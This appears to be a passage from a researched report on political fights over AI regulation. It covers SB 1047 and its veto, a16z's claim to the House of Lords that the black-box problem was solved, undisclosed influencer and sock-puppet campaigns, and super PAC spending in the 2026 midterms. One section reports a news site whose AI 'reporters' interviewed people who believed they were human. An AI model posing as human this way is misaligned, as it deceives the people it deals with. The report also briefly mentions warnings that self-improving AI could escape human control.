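Midha's broader prediction was that cheaper computing would bring small developers under the law. This was weak for companies training their own models, because fewer models of a given size cost $100 million as computing gets cheaper. His other reason, that better algorithms would let smaller models match today's large ones, implies that the bill would cover too few dangerous models rather than too many harmless ones. But whatever the threshold, startups could have suffered indirectly by losing access to a model that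 a court had shut down or that its developer had decided not to release.

### The end of open models

Midha said in an interview that the bill would leave American open-source AI research "completely crushed." Afterward, a16z made a similar claim in an open letter, which Fortune (2024) reported. The argument was based on the bill's shutdown requirement, since a developer that has published its weights cannot switch off other people's copies.

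The legislature had tried to fix this before Midha's interview appeared. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes an amendment that removed the shutdown duty for models offered under a license open to anyone. The Assembly committee then assured the open-source community in its analysis that developers would need to shut down only models they controlled. But the definition in the same analysis covered "a covered model" without qualification, and mentioned control only for derivatives, meaning copies and modified versions. Brookings calls the wording ambiguous. In August, a16z's lawyers read it as covering models outside a developer's control, and the text supported that reading, regardless of what Wiener had intended. The final amendments made the objection moot by limiting the duty to models "controlled by a developer."

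The amendments resolved only some of the concerns about open models. Brookings notes that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore decide that publishing the weights of a dangerous model was careless, and a developer that feared such a verdict might not publish them. "Completely crushed" presents this possibility as a certainty, but the prediction is based on a real incentive.

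### Anthropic's two letters and the veto

Anthropic objected to many of the same provisions. On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly that it did not support the bill as written but would if the legislature adopted its amendments. It wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division, delete the references to perjury, and allow 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours. Above all, it wanted the state not to judge the content of safety plans in advance. Developers would instead have to publish a plan and be honest about it, and a bad plan would count against them in court if a catastrophe followed. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best practices, so officials might well mandate the wrong ones.

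The legislature accepted many of these changes. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had suggested. It believed, without being certain, that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs." It still worried about the rules for auditors and about court orders issued before any harm. It also said the bill's supporters had recognized too late how much opposition the bill's unnecessary burdens had caused. When it endorsed SB 53 a year later, Anthropic said that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued the earlier bill.

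The letters show that a company could criticize the bill's enforcement without falsely claiming that it would send careless developers to prison. They also fit poorly with the theory that Anthropic wants the strictest rules it can get. Brookings thought Anthropic's requested limit on lawsuits had significantly weakened the bill's protection.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. His message gives reasons quite different from a16z's most quotable claims, and mentions neither prison nor open models. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and said California could not wait for a catastrophe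 before acting.

The veto therefore does not show that misinformation killed the bill. Members of Congress from the governor's own party had also opposed it. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote on August 19, after the main amendments, that the bill still had "substantial problems." But false claims may have influenced the amendments. According to Brookings, one such claim probably helped get "reasonable assurance" replaced with the lower standard of "reasonable care."

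### The black box in the House of Lords

The clearest case of misinformation is a16z's claim to the British parliament that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved" the "black box" problem. People can read every number in a model and still be unable to say why it gives a particular answer, which is a common argument for caution. The claim appears in Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models*, submitted to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. The committee took evidence on the subject between July and September 2023, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. The submission argued for open models, which it said gave academics "an unbounded laboratory," and said that resolving the black box problem ensured the integrity of these models.

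Research published that year contradicts this. In May 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations for all 307,200 neurons (small computing units) in the much older GPT-2, then scored each explanation by how well it predicted when the neuron would be active. Only about a thousand scored 0.8 or more, where 1 is perfect, and the researchers said that most scored poorly. In October, Anthropic published "Towards Monosemanticity," then among the most encouraging results in the field. It broke the activity of a model with a single layer and 512 neurons into thousands of patterns that people could mostly interpret. Researchers had not yet extended the method to commercial models, which had dozens of layers, though they could reasonably hope to.

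The problem remains open three years later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, and that Anthropic's team was turning to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team has made progress at translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic uses tools that do this to monitor its models, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defense. Anthropic is a party to this dispute, but here it was admitting the limits of its own research.

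a16z could fairly have told the Lords that open weights let more people work on the problem. It said instead that the problem was solved. The error mattered because it removed a reason for caution about the very models the firm wanted to protect. Whether its authors knew better is a separate question, and the sentence alone cannot answer it.

### Build American AI and its contractors

In 2026, critics turned their attention to Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, the super PAC network that a16z helped fund. Most of the conduct they criticize involves hiding who is speaking.

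Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers, learned of one campaign when someone offered her money to join it. Her Wired story *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describes an April 2026 Instagram video in which a lifestyle influencer with 1.4 million followers praised American-made AI. The influencer labeled the video an advertisement but did not say that Build American AI had paid for it. Marketing agencies were offering other influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to warn about Chinese AI. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, highlighted that the campaign targeted influencers with left-leaning female audiences. Even viewers who agree with the message about China might want to know that an industry group paid for it.

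Build American AI also claimed to have more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to recruit them. The people who signed up may have been sincere, so the claim is closer to a one-sided summary than a fabrication.

A more serious charge involves sock puppet accounts. Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project connected Build American AI to two accounts on X that posed as opponents. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who fear AI, and @JonathanDoomer pretended to be one of them. According to Lovely's newsletter Obsolete, which recounts their findings, @JonathanDoomer posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911" two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman's property. People associated with the super PAC later blamed such language for attacks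 on Altman. If the attribution is right, the network was paying for an account that caricatured its opponents and used the kind of violent language its own side condemned.

The third episode began when Nathan Calvin of Encode received an email from a "Michael Chen," who said he was a reporter for The Wire by Acutus. Chen already had a full headline and offered only a written interview. Johnston (2026), in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, ran the site's 94 articles through a detector, which classified all but three as wholly or partly AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, but the site's public code contained fields for an "AI interviewer," which is strong evidence that software was conducting the interviews. A Harvard professor had already given the site an interview, believing its reporters were human.

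The evidence about who was behind the site is weaker. Johnston found that the president of Novus, a public relations firm, had promoted the site's articles, that Novus listed the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client, and that Targeted Victory's chief executive had co-founded Leading the Future. Futurism called this "not a smoking gun." Leading the Future acknowledged a more direct link in a reply that Obsolete reproduces, saying that a third-party vendor had used the site "without our knowledge" and that it had ended the relationship. By August the site had published nothing since it was exposed, and it had attracted almost no readers, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026).

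Johnston's investigation appeared in Model Republic, a publication of the Midas Project, which criticizes the industry. Johnston says the same political operation had targeted him with an anonymous account. Readers can check the site's code themselves, but they have to rely more on his judgment about who gave the orders.

### What connects this to a16z

a16z has funded Leading the Future, and the firm's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, took part in the early conversations that led to the network's creation. Other backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as well as Joe Lonsdale and the AI company Perplexity (Rafael, 2026). Critics emphasize different backers. Johnston's headline called the network "OpenAI's super PAC," while The Tech Oversight Project listed a16z among its funders. OpenAI says that it has given the network no money or other support and that Brockman acts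 in a personal capacity, whereas a16z itself is a donor.

None of the reporting shows that anyone at a16z ordered, approved or knew about the influencer contracts, the fake accounts or the news site. The firm invested $1 million in Doublespeed, a startup that sells access to fake social media accounts, but Johnston's account of that company does not link it to Build American AI. a16z is answerable for the SB 1047 interview and the Lords submission because it published the interview and signed the submission. It bears a funder's responsibility for the conduct of Build American AI, and that responsibility grows if it keeps paying after the exposures without demanding changes.

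## The charge of buying influence, made by both sides

In "Why AI Will Save the World," Andreessen wrote that some people who seem sincerely worried about AI are really acting out of financial interest, because AI safety researchers are "paid to be doomers." Safety advocates make a similar charge about the politicians and campaigns that a16z's founders fund.

Calling someone's views "paid for" may mean that money changed them, but more often it means that a donor funded people who already agreed, through salaries, staff or advertising. Such funding can distort a debate without making the recipients insincere, because views with rich backers get more of a hearing than they would have earned on their own. The same questions apply to both sides: who gives, how much, how openly, for what purpose, and whether the giver profits if the spending achieves that purpose.

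### Effective altruist money in Washington

In 2021 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, added about $39 million to its founding gift to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In 2023 it gave over $15 million to RAND, a research institute whose staff helped with President Biden's executive order on AI. Politico reported on that connection the same year. It also reported that Open Philanthropy was funding, through the Horizon Institute, more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon replied that its program promotes no policy agenda, and RAND defended its independence from donors.

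Those replies only partly answer the charge. A donor who picks a like-minded institute doesn't need to give it instructions, and a congressional office with no AI expert of its own will rely on one whose salary comes from outside. But the American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973, and few people call that a takeover.

Coefficient Giving is fairly open about its grants. It publishes most of them in a searchable database, and its critics took many of their figures from it. It is harder to say whether the donors profit from their giving. Moskovitz and Tallinn invested early in Anthropic, but they also fund some groups that want the company to slow down or stop, and those grants work against the value of their shares.

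### One network or several

a16z's allies often treat Anthropic, the EA donors and the safety groups as a single operation. That was always an exaggeration, and in November 2026 it became very hard to defend.

On November 18, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." They object that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build AI that improves itself, while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also say the company has weakened its safety pledges and "lobbied for self-serving regulation."

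Sacks could have used that last phrase, but the center means nearly the opposite by it. Sacks thinks Anthropic lobbied for rules that were too strict. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the center's complaint that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills and, in February, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development.

The signers include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; three people from the Future of Life Institute; and the heads of several groups that campaign for a pause. Tyler Johnston, whose investigations of a16z and its allies appear earlier, also signed. The Center for AI Safety itself received about $9 million in general support from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023. These signatures count against the idea that EA donors funded the groups for Anthropic's benefit.

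Nobody on the launch-day list of about 90 names gives an affiliation with a16z, but a few have some connection to the firm. Guillaume Verdon, who posts as "Beff Jezos," founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Andreessen named him one of the "patron saints" of techno-optimism in his 2023 manifesto. George Hotz also signed, and a16z funded his driver-assistance company, comma.ai, in 2016. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the list had grown to more than 1,000 names by November 24. Some signers have commercial interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, has advised xAI.

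The split isn't simply between Anthropic and everyone else. No one from Coefficient Giving, Redwood Research or Encode was on the launch-day list. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with taking bold stands at substantial cost but still thinks its safety culture is inadequate, which puts him somewhere between the statement's view and the company's. The network charge is right only in that many of these groups share donors, training programs and a belief that advanced AI is dangerous, but they don't share a client.

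### a16z's campaign for preemption

a16z wants one federal rulebook for AI that overrides most state laws on how companies build models. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year freeze on enforcing state AI laws, as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate's version tied the freeze to federal broadband money, so that a state could keep its laws if it gave up the funds. a16z supported the freeze. Senators struck it out by 99 votes to 1, and an attempt that fall to attach preemption to the annual defense bill also failed.

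Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on December 11, 2025. He directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found onerous and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, and SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks later.

Johnston writes that a16z "successfully pushed for" the order, but outsiders can't tell how much of it was due to the firm. a16z certainly wanted the order, and its former partner Sriram Krishnan was advising the White House. But Sacks was also at the White House and had his own views, and OpenAI, Google and Meta had all asked for federal rules to replace state rules.

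The firm denies that it opposes all AI regulation. Its lawyers have argued that states should punish harmful uses of AI within their borders while Congress governs the development of models. They say a startup cannot follow fifty different sets of rules. In December 2025 the firm published a plan for a federal law that included protections for children and some transparency duties for developers. But the freeze it supported earlier that year would have suspended state laws without setting federal safety standards to replace them. Legislators who worried about AI would have had to give up the state rules and trust Congress to write better ones later.

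### The founders' gifts and the Delaware companies

Andreessen and Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Their combined $50 million is roughly a third of the more than $140 million the network raised. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the largest donors. By mid-April the network had over $51 million on hand, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026).

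The purpose of these gifts is public, and so are the donors, because super PACs have to name them. The donors' interest is also clear, since lighter rules would save many of a16z's companies money. John O'Farrell, who was the firm's first general partner, added his own criticism in an essay in June 2026.

Much less is publicly known about where the money went afterward. On May 5, 2026, Campaign Legal Center (2026), a nonprofit that monitors election money, filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission against American Mission and Think Big, the network's Republican and Democratic arms. Super PACs must report whom they pay. The center alleges that these two paid almost everything to shell companies, which then hired the real contractors. Each had sent more than 90 percent of its spending, over $10 million in all, to a pair of Delaware corporations, according to Bloomberg Government's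 *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). Both corporations had registered on the same day in 2025 and listed mail centers as their addresses.

By late October the sum had passed $30 million. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) notes that Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

Whether this is illegal depends on what the two companies do. The commission has long allowed a campaign to report its payment to a consultant without listing everyone the consultant then pays. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* calls it "inconceivable" that such new and unknown companies could provide the range of services the super PACs report. If the companies exist only to hide the contractors, the center says, the law requires the super PACs to name those contractors.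 The complaint remains an allegation, but voters who see an ad from Think Big cannot find out who made it, although they can find out who funded it.

### What Anthropic's money may be used for

Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) describes both gifts as support for public education and policy work that "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate." But in February, a Bloomberg Law headline had described the first gift as money for candidates: *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

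Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) explains that federal law lets a nonprofit like Public First Action run issue ads, which promote a cause without telling anyone how to vote. The restriction on Anthropic's gifts is therefore real, but it matters less than it sounds because if Anthropic pays for an organization's issue ads and policy staff, other donors' money is free for elections.

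People at Anthropic have also given money that carries no such limit. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to a super PAC in the Public First network (Baeza Garcia, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, 2026). He and five employees together gave over $2.2 million, according to Bloomberg, as cited in InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026) ("Anthropic and OpenAI Invest Almost $30 Million in the US Election Process"). In April the company set up AnthroPAC, which accepts voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year from each employee and can give directly to candidates of both parties (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*, 2026).

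On openness the safety side does worse here than a16z's founders. Public First Action is a nonprofit and does not have to name its donors. At the end of June it announced that it had raised more than $80 million, and a source told Axios for *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* that Anthropic had given nothing since its first $20 million. So at least $60 million, three quarters of the total, came from others, and the public knows only some of their names. (Build American AI, on the other side, has the same privilege.)

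Anthropic could profit from some of the policies it is paying to promote. In announcing the July gift, it called for independent testing and for a government power to block dangerous models, both of which would burden the company. But it also asked for curbs on "distillation attacks," in which a competitor trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, and those curbs would directly protect Claude. However, Public First Action opposes the preemption of state AI laws, while Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have preempted several. If Anthropic controlled the group, it would presumably have made the group adopt its position.

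### The two networks' totals

Federal filings record what each network spent on ads and other direct efforts to elect or defeat candidates. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $50.7 million in spending by the two networks in the primaries.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | over $140 million | over $80 million by the end of June |
| Spent on federal primaries | $27.4 million | $23.3 million |
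| Spent on the general election by October 26 | $7.4 million | $1.1 million |
| Spent on Alex Bores | $8.2 million against | $13.2 million for |

Public First puts its spending at over $63 million, about $39 million more than the filings show. Both figures can be right, because the federal count generally leaves out staff, lobbying, state races, and issue ads that don't name a candidate shortly before an election. The gap is close to the $40 million that Anthropic gave for purposes other than elections, though that may be a coincidence.

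Leading the Future has a larger gap. It had spent about $35 million on federal races by late October and finished with just over $20 million. Those two figures leave about $85 million of its reported total unexplained. Some of that may have been pledges that donors never paid, and some may have gone to Build American AI, state races and consultants.

### The Bores race

The networks fought hardest over one House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future set out to defeat him as a warning to other legislators. Many of its ads had little to do with AI and instead attacked Bores, a former Palantir employee, over that company's work for the immigration authorities, even though Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale backs the network.

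Far more outside money supported Bores than opposed him. Estimates of the support range from $13 million to $19 million, mostly because some count only the Public First network and others include every super PAC that favors AI safeguards. The higher figure comes from *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). That headline is a little unfair to both companies, because OpenAI says it gave Leading the Future nothing and Anthropic had barred the use of its gift in elections.

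On June 23 Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who got 39 percent of the vote. Lasher had been the favorite, with $10 million of support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. He told the "two big AI companies" in his victory speech that he would take no cues from either, and he promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores.

Bores, whom Leading the Future opposed, lost to a congressional candidate with similar views on AI, even though Public First outspent Leading the Future in support of him. Bloomberg's money was also in the race, so nobody can say whether the attack ads decided it. Bores said afterward that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

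### November

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle, according to a count Stan cites from the writer Molly White's tracker. A larger figure that also circulates, $250 million, comes from White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) and includes $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry. The crypto industry alone funded the most expensive defeat in that combined total, the $64 million effort to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate.

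Two of Leading the Future's super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, the most the network spent on any competitive general election race. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline." Most of the network's other general election money went to safe seats. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," but the Republicans it had backed also did poorly. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost.

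These results were bad for the donors, but they are weak evidence about what political money can do. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats took control of Congress in a year when anger over data centers hurt the industry. On the same night, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. A Republican who lost with $5 million of AI money behind her might have lost by more without it.

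Victories are just as hard to interpret. White uses the example of Fairshake, the crypto network on which Leading the Future modeled itself. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. A donor can therefore build an impressive record by giving to people who would have won anyway. Pete Ricketts, the Nebraska senator, kept his seat with about $260,000 of help from Public First, but crypto groups had spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent, so his win is weak evidence of success for the AI safeguards side.

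Voters may not care enough about AI for ads to sway them on it. Rogelberg cites a survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th in importance out of 39 issues, though it had risen faster than any other. That may be why, in Manhattan, Leading the Future talked about immigration.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the spending was partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted to show that whoever led a push for AI rules without the industry would become a target, and Public First wanted to show that such a person would have help. If he is right, election results don't measure much of what the donors were paying for. They don't show whether a legislator quietly dropped a bill after watching $8 million go into attacks on Bores, or introduced one because Public First spent even more defending Bores.
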